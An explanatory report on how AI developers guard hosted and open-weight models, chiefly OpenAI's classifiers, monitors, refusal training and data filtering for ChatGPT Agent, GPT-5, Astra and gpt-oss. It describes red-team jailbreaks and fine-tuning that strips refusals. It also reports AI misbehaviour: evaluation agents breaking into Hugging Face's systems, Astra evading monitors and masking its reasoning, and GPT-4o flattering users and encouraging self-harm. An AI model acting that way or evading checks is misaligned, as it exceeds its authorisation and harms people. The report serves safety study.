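# How AI developers guard hosted models and open-weight models differently

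## Hosted models, downloadable models and the safeguards each allows

A large AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, often more than a hundred billion of them. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of fragments of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the part that captures what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

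Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, and people reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often loosely call such models "open source", although most developers publish the weights but not the training data.

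Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers audit it, organisations run it on their own premises without sending sensitive data to anyone, and small laboratories build on work they could not have paid for. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these benefits at length before discussing the dangers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

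Some developers keep their strongest models on servers and release others for download. A developer that relies on different safeguards for the two groups has a split safeguard strategy. The best documented case is OpenAI, which runs the models behind ChatGPT on servers and published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the developer can monitor. The developer can see what people ask for, change the model overnight, close an account, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version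 without users having to do anything.

OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". A developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working on every machine that holds it. The developer can also take down the download page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this in some cases because it slows the spread, but acknowledges that it cannot reverse a release.

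The remaining safeguard is the licence, the legal terms attached to the download. Özcan and colleagues doubt that it is very effective. They cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though its licence forbade military use.

Downloaders can also tamper with a model, which means changing it to weaken its safeguards or add harmful skills. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning the largest models takes costly hardware and some expertise, and Tse and colleagues accept that this keeps many people out. But once one competent team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded the altered copy, ordinary users need only download it.

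### Five methods, and who can undo them

Input and output classifiers are models separate from the main one. The input classifier scores the request before the main model receives it, the output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it, and either can stop the exchange. Some developers publish classifiers alongside their open weights. The UK AI Security Institute considers these useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products. They don't stop a user who wants to remove them, because that user decides which programs run.

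Monitoring means reviewing use over time, by machine or by people, so that the developer can warn users or restrict or close their accounts. It can catch misuse that checks on single requests miss, such as a user splitting one dangerous task into a dozen innocent-looking questions. To do this, the developer needs the requests and the accounts in one place. For open weights, Tse and colleagues list partial substitutes, such as hidden marks in a model's output and checks on altered copies that people share publicly, but concede that these do not make up for the lack of monitoring.

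In refusal training, which follows pretraining, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it declines similar ones too. The result is stored in the weights, so people who download the model get it too, but they can reverse it with more training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo even the versions that researchers have designed to resist tampering. Users of a hosted model can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to evade the training, but the training stays in place for the next user.

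Pretraining data filtering removes or reduces hazardous documents before the model trains on them, so that it learns less about the subject. Downsampling, a weak form of filtering, keeps only a share of a dataset, such as half. Filtering adds no component that a user could delete. A determined user can still try to train the model on the missing material, and the evidence on gpt-oss complicates the question of how much such training a filter can withstand. A user can also paste the missing material into the request. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them once given a relevant textbook or paper.

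Developers often list adversarial fine-tuning tests among their safeguards, but these tests measure risk without reducing it. Before release, the developer trains a copy of its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and measures the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for gpt-oss, and OpenAI calls it malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The test doesn't change the weights to be released, so it can affect only the decision to publish them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that fine-tuned its own Inkling models in this way, compares such research to crash-testing cars. The comparison is fair because a crash test also measures a risk without making the car any stronger.

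| Method | When the developer must decide | Who can remove it from a hosted model | Who can remove it from a downloaded model | Repair after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Any time for a hosted model; by release day if they ship with the weights | The developer, or a partner that runs the servers | Anyone who runs the model, by leaving them out | Hosted: yes, at once. Open-weight: only for users who choose to install the new version |
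| Monitoring | Any time | The developer or partner | Nobody needs to, since no central record exists | Hosted: yes. Open-weight: nothing to repair |
| Refusal training | Before release; revisable later on a server | The developer | Anyone able to fine-tune, or to find a copy that someone else has altered | Hosted: retrain and swap. Open-weight: a new version, with the old one still in circulation |
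| Pretraining data filtering | Before pretraining starts | The developer, by further training | Nobody directly; users can try to teach or supply what is missing | Usually a new pretraining run; a host can add classifiers meanwhile |
| Adversarial fine-tuning test | Before release, if it is to inform the release | Does not apply: it blocks nothing | Does not apply | The developer can repeat the test but cannot recall the weights |

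Safeguards that sit outside a model's weights are the easiest for its developer to repair and, for the same reason, the easiest for a downloader to remove. Filtering the training data holds up best after the weights are released, but the developer has to decide on the filter before there is a model to examine. Casper and colleagues note that a badly built filter may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, when the developer might have to start again.

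### A classifier on a server and on a laptop

As an invented example, suppose a company hosts a model on its own servers behind a classifier that stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, a user who tries twenty times has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But those twenty attempts also leave, on average, nineteen blocked requests on one account, a pattern that monitoring is meant to detect. The company can close the account, study any request that succeeded and retrain the classifier on it by the following week.

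Now suppose the company publishes the same model together with the same classifier. A user who wants harmful answers can run the model without the classifier, which then stops none of the 100 requests. The company has no log of the attempt and no account to close. If the model's refusal training still turns away 60 of the 100, the user gets 40 answers at the first try, and close to 100 after a short fine-tuning run or after downloading a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals. The figure of 95 was correct for the company's server but gave no information about the weights.

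Hosted models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private copy that stays on its servers. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from both Llama-2, which is open-weight, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is hosted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting open weights, uses this result as part of its case, arguing that restricting downloads closes one route without fixing the underlying weakness.

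Refusal training is fragile wherever users can train the model, but the other safeguards are less affected because they depend mostly on who controls the computers running it. A company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, run classifiers over the altered model's answers and cancel the customer's access. For that reason, Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, places its risk between that of ordinary API access and that of published weights.

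Releasing one model's weights may also weaken the safeguards on another model. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that are harder to find under a host's controls. A developer that releases both kinds may therefore expose weaknesses in its own closed models.

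### Two arguments for release

Several developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the important threshold for release is "High". A model reaches it in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could otherwise get.

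A hosted model can still be released after it crosses the High threshold. OpenAI's framework bars deployment of a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and its threat models take the company's safeguards into account. The company can therefore argue that a model capable of serious harm if unguarded may be released because its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI used this argument in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system, while treating it as High in biology and chemistry. The framework's wording may have changed since then, because the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

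The argument for releasing a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards, because nobody can promise that they will stay in place. The developer has to show that the model stays below the capability threshold without them, even after the best tampering its testers can manage. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. ChatGPT Agent would have failed that test before any fine-tuning. A developer that applies both arguments consistently will host some models that it would refuse to publish, even if it thinks the safeguards on each are equally good.

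Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, because its score on release day doesn't reflect abilities that a well-resourced user can add later.

The hosted-model argument depends on the developer judging its safeguards correctly, but the developer can recover if it gets them wrong. The open-weight argument depends on the testers being at least as good as the attackers, including attackers with better methods two years later. If the testers fall short, the mistake is permanent. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines' report on Inkling came four months later.

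### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people can already do with models and tools that others have released. For Inkling, Thinking Machines removed the refusals from its models, tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk, since anyone could already download a model that was as strong or stronger.

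Absolute risk is the harm a model makes possible, regardless of what else is available. A hypothetical example shows why it matters to distinguish this from the risk a model adds. Suppose a score of 60 on a biology test marks the dangerous level, and the best downloadable model scores 50. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model added almost nothing, but after the fifth release anyone can download a model that scores 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this drift, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each step.

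OpenAI's question about High capability concerns absolute risk, while its question about whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models generally concerns marginal risk. The answers agreed, which made the decision easier. The decision is harder when a model reaches the threshold and a rival's equally dangerous model is already public. On the marginal view, withholding the new model protects almost nobody, because an attacker will use the other one. But models with equal test scores may still differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as how easily they can be fine-tuned or how often they make things up, a limitation that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their own comparison. Every such release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer measures its own model.

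## OpenAI's hosted models: classifiers, monitoring and account controls

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on 5 August and released GPT-5, a hosted model whose reasoning version it also treated as High, on 7 August. Within three weeks, it therefore had to decide what safeguards a hosted High model needs and what safeguards a weaker model needs before anyone can download it.

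### A precaution on mixed evidence

OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its previous models had already come close to that threshold, and the new one improved on them only slightly. OpenAI reasoned that enough small improvements would eventually bring a model past the threshold, so it chose to treat this one as if it had already crossed it.

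The outside evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave ChatGPT Agent ten questions that required an extensive literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On fifteen hard virology questions, it failed as o3 had. Seven biology experts who tested a version without refusals rated its answers close to a specialist's but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks. They thought its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

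Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." Most of those safeguards run on OpenAI's servers.

### From a refusal to a ban

OpenAI designed its defences mainly around an attacker who returns to the model repeatedly, over weeks or months, for help in obtaining or making a known pathogen. It worked with biosecurity experts to map the steps the attacker would need to complete, and concentrated on those where a model would help most. It also sorted biological content by danger. Help with weapons has hardly any legitimate use. Detailed help with modifying or growing a virus is "dual-use", because both vaccine researchers and attackers need it. The model may give general scientific explanations, which carry little risk.

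If a user asks ChatGPT Agent for step-by-step instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the first safeguard is the model's refusal training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics.

If a user finds a jailbreak and the model begins to comply, the answer still has to pass a two-stage check. A fast classifier first detects whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor assesses how dangerous the text is and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer in every ChatGPT Agent conversation. Because the classifier filters by topic first, OpenAI doesn't have to run the slower model on unrelated text.

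OpenAI also uses automated systems to scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Human reviewers, including biothreat experts, examine what the systems find. OpenAI can then ban the user, check whether the same person returns under another account and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

The company keeps fixing weaknesses in these defences after release. It runs a bounty programme for researchers who find universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. When someone reports one, staff reproduce it, update the automated systems and consider whether the model needs retraining.

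### Recall and precision

OpenAI tested refusal training separately from the other safeguards. ChatGPT Agent responded safely 87.9 per cent of the time to prompts by experts with biosafety-relevant doctorates who were trying to extract forbidden material, and 96.9 per cent of the time to a hard sample of prompts resembling real use. The scores for o4-mini, a model below the High threshold, were 77.9 and 90.5 per cent.

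OpenAI published recall and precision for the classifier and the monitor. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a system catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are relevant.

| Safeguard | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Any conversation about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately hard examples | Weapons help or dangerous dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

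Of 1,000 biology conversations, the classifier would miss 40 and pass the rest to the monitor. About a quarter of what it passes on is unrelated to biology, which uses extra computing time but doesn't block anyone. The monitor's mistakes matter more. It would miss 162 of every 1,000 dangerous exchanges in its test set, and 353 of every 1,000 exchanges it flagged would be acceptable. OpenAI chose to favour recall over precision, accepting that the system would sometimes block legitimate work.

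These figures can't be reliably combined into an overall success rate, because each comes from a different test. If 12.1 per cent of expert attacks get past the refusals, and the two monitoring stages together catch about 80 per cent of those, roughly 2.4 per cent would succeed. The true rate could be lower, because OpenAI built the monitor's test partly from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may do better on ordinary attacks. It could also be higher, because the calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a skilled attacker will look for a method that defeats them all at once, as several groups of testers did.

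### What the testers found

Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates examined ChatGPT Agent before its release, using early versions of the monitoring. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, which began on o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. According to OpenAI's account of the collaboration, the testers had access to unreleased safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the monitors' written reasoning. An ordinary attacker would not have this help, so the seven attacks are weaker evidence of what a criminal could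 manage in the same time. They are still strong evidence that the early system had weaknesses OpenAI had not found on its own.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some safeguards but not all. It warned that the defences depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

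OpenAI also tested whether the guarded model would help novices. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes on producing biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On abrin, a plant toxin, they averaged 50.5 per cent with the model and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 of a standard deviation, and found none. The study could have missed a smaller benefit. OpenAI also expects a real attacker to persist for weeks or months, so hour-long quizzes are weak support for its claim that users cannot assemble dangerous knowledge bit by bit.

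OpenAI tested its account bans by running two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. The testers were easy to spot because OpenAI had instructed them to try to extract weapons information. An attacker who mixed a few such questions into months of ordinary work would be harder to detect.

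### GPT-5 and customers OpenAI cannot see

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused ChatGPT Agent's classifier and monitor without testing them again. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) therefore repeats the same recall and precision figures, although people use a general chatbot differently from an agent. OpenAI did change the refusal training by introducing "safe completions", which train a model to make its answer safe instead of simply deciding whether to refuse. A question about a virus can then get a general answer without the dangerous detail. On the two tests used for ChatGPT Agent, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 92.1 and 95.7 per cent, compared with 82.9 and 89.9 per cent for o3.

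GPT-5 was also the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, which made account controls harder to apply. ChatGPT users have their own OpenAI accounts, but with the API, a software company holds the account and its customers type the requests, so one customer's misuse can look like misuse by the whole company. OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier that developers can use to tell their users apart. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for dangerous biological information, it recommends that the developer use the field and may cut off a developer who declines.

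Once it can identify a suspicious user, OpenAI can hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it, interrupt an answer, or reject all further requests from that person. It may also require a developer to provide identity or payment details. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI stores none of their output, but it still screens that output for biological and chemical danger as the model produces it.

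Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology fields spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced information specific enough to be useful for a weapon. According to OpenAI, the monitor would have blocked those three. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, collected 28,367 attempts, fewer than 1 per cent of which led to a successful report. OpenAI examined 60 of the successes and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

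The more skilled testers had more success. FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring, but it made the answers substantially worse. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own refusals without making it less capable, and one that evaded every safeguard. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the card, and argued that developing the attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban.

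This argument is central to how OpenAI justifies releasing a High model. OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release, but it considers the risk sufficiently low because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expects to find and fix the ones that become public. All three reasons are considerably weaker once an attacker has the weights.

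### Cybersecurity, from High to Critical

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. High covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on three separate hacking tests. OpenAI considered those tests necessary but not sufficient evidence of High ability, so it again described the decision as a precaution.

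OpenAI's cyber safeguards followed the pattern of its biological ones, but added a way to reroute requests. When automated monitors detect suspicious activity, they can send the request to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills, so the user still gets an answer, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed on 5 March, was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

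The dual-use problem is worse in cybersecurity, because a defender looking for flaws in a company's software does much the same work as an attacker. OpenAI responded with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI vetted security professionals and then loosened the classifiers for their accounts so that they could analyse malicious software or test whether a fix worked. The safeguards still blocked activities such as stealing passwords.

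On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

The evidence for Astra was far more direct than for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts gave the model a browser's source code and a goal but no ideas for reaching it. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226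 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the case for rating Astra Critical rests largely on OpenAI's own experiments.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a stricter version of the same defences. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat, since OpenAI notes in the system card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from programs instructed to break earlier models. Astra's own score is more convincing because half of each set came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own resistance.

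OpenAI trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal policy to users the company considers higher-risk, and gave the monitors more of those users' past conversations to examine. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that most customers receive a version without the most advanced hacking functions. Those functions went first to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations.

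OpenAI also had to guard against Astra itself. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI believes its existing customer safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident shows that external safeguards protect only the settings where the developer applies them, even on its own machines. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions and stops tasks that look unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to, and that it had become better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

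### Which of these controls need a server

Only the training would travel with the weights if OpenAI published one of these models.

| Control | Does it need OpenAI's servers? | What would remain after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and safe completions | No | The trained behaviour, until someone trains it away |
| Fast classifier and reasoning monitor | Yes, if users are not to switch them off | Optional programs, if OpenAI released them |
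| Holding back or interrupting an answer | Yes | Nothing |
| Sending a request to a weaker model | Yes | Nothing |
| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | Partly: training creates the stricter setting, and OpenAI decides who gets it | A setting under the user's control |
| Identity checks, account review and bans | Yes | Nothing |
| Looser limits for vetted professionals | Yes | The same access for everyone |

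The right-hand column also describes what would happen if someone stole the weights, which is why OpenAI counts protection against theft among its biological safeguards. It lists restricted access, hardened computers and monitoring of data leaving its systems, and for Astra it added encryption of the stored model. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. A blog post titled *ChatGPT Agent*, published a week after that model's release, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for High models. It also called the standard too vague for outsiders to test such a claim.

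### What OpenAI says about training data

OpenAI has published little about filtering the training data of these hosted models, and none of it mentions biology or hacking. The ChatGPT Agent card does not describe the training data. The GPT-5 card describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It mentions reducing personal information and excluding harmful or sensitive material, and gives sexual content involving minors as its example. The card's list of safeguards against biological weapons begins with training the model to refuse and does not include a data filter.

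OpenAI says even less about Astra, whose data went through a processing pipeline that reduces personal information, among other things. It attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in the mix of pretraining data, but those changes concern whether the model respects limits. OpenAI does not present them as a way to keep hacking knowledge out of the model.

None of this proves that OpenAI left hazardous material in the training data. It had filtered such material from the data for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, and it reused that filter for gpt-oss. But a company with good account controls might prefer not to filter heavily, because a model that had never learned the material would be much less useful to vetted experts. OpenAI does not give this reason, though its access programmes promise vetted biologists and security professionals detailed answers that other users cannot get.

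## gpt-oss: what OpenAI built into the weights

OpenAI released two downloadable models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs 16 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop has. OpenAI can't monitor a downloaded model or ban its users, so its safeguards for gpt-oss had to come from the training, the terms of use and advice to the companies that would run it.

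### What OpenAI did before release

OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens (word fragments), with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It filtered this text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It used the filter it had built for GPT-4o, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material.

OpenAI also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data. According to Wallace and colleagues, it downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. It had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability.

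After pretraining, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests using a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. As released, gpt-oss-120b refuses about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI tested both models on deliberately hard conversations modelled on real use. gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about non-violent crime 69.2 per cent of the time, against 65.8 per cent for o4-mini, and about violent wrongdoing 81.7 per cent of the time, against 84.5 per cent. When OpenAI wrapped requests about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, both models avoided unsafe answers about 98 per cent of the time.

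OpenAI trains its models to put the instructions of whoever runs a service above those of the user. When a user's message tried to override such an instruction, gpt-oss-120b kept to the instruction 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for o4-mini. A company that relies on a standing instruction to keep its chatbot off a topic therefore gets less protection from gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from its own hosted model. Companies can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they meet, as OpenAI points out, but fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues brought the refusal rate close to zero with an extra round of training that rewarded compliance, and the model kept its general abilities.

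OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, with a usage policy, but it cannot check whether people follow that policy on private machines. It tells companies that some of them will need to add safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. It published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the models. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep bad thoughts out of its written reasoning, because its earlier research had found that a model trained that way can learn to hide its thinking and keep misbehaving. A company that runs gpt-oss can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, although OpenAI warns against showing it to customers unfiltered.

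### A classifier that others may use

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI supplied one of the missing parts, a text classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, fine-tuned from gpt-oss, that classify content according to a policy the developer writes and output their reasoning with the verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site one about fake reviews. Most classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining them, whereas a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy.

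The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI uses for the slower stage of its biology checks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16 per cent of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. The open models are about as accurate as Safety Reasoner. They scored slightly higher on a moderation benchmark that OpenAI published in 2022, though the difference was not significant, and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

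When OpenAI enforces a classifier on its own servers, it writes the policy, pays for the computing and decides what happens to a flagged answer, and the user has no say. OpenAI only offers gpt-oss-safeguard to developers, who decide "how, if at all," to use the results.

A firm could run gpt-oss as a tutoring service and screen every answer with gpt-oss-safeguard under a strict biology policy. Because the firm hosts the model, its students could not switch the classifier off, just as ChatGPT's users cannot switch off OpenAI's. But a rival firm could leave the classifier out to save on computing costs, and so could someone running the model at home.

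### The comparison with o4-mini

Downloaders can undo the refusals and leave out the classifier, so it matters a good deal whether OpenAI's changes to the pretraining data left a gap in the model's knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether halving the biology data had weakened gpt-oss on biology by comparing it with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general tests. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b gets 80.1 per cent and o4-mini 81.4. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have fallen behind o4-mini on biology. Refusals would have distorted the comparison, so the team trained them out of o4-mini with the same mixture of data it had used on gpt-oss. The two models' biology scores were also close, and gpt-oss was "not off trend" on biology.

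Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add, more reassuringly, that if training on half as much biology made so little difference, an attacker who resumes pretraining gpt-oss on biology texts may not gain much quickly either.

How reassuring this is depends on which texts the attacker uses. More ordinary biology might add little, but a serious attacker would want the documents that the CBRN filter removed, and OpenAI did not try adding those back. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, so restoring the filtered documents could bring further gains. The difference they describe between gpt-oss's data and o4-mini's is the downsampling, so comparing the two models shows the effect of halving the biology data but not the effect of the CBRN filter.

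It is also a rough test, because the models differ in more than their biology data. A clean test would need two models that differed only in that data, and training gpt-oss-120b alone took OpenAI 2.1 million processor-hours. Still, other scores support the same conclusion. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 per cent, well ahead of o4-mini at 50.1 and close to the larger o3 at 59.8. Medicine and virology are different subjects, but removing much of the model's biology knowledge would probably have lowered its HealthBench score somewhat.

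### Stricter filters on smaller models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran a controlled test on models small enough for them to pretrain from scratch. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on the same number of tokens, about 550 billion, and varied what they filtered out of the training data.

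The filter began with a list of keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Any training document containing at least two of the keywords was flagged. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining set and 9.36 per cent of the data for a shorter final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents from that final phase to a small classifier, which restored many of them and reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

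O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format, in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but still scored higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful topics. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

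The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the hazardous text for 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, by a margin more than ten times that of the defences the team had added after pretraining for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

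The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. On 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. That is a serious weakness in a model that can browse the web. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, most of the biology gains came from browsing and from removing refusals. O'Brien and colleagues answer that people who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help. This is somewhat persuasive for simple facts, but less so for a long paper that a novice can't follow.

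This weakness could even be useful on a server. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a hosted model's training data, then let only trusted users connect the model to a library of dual-use material. OpenAI's vetted biologists could in principle get detailed answers that way, without the knowledge being stored in weights that somebody might steal.

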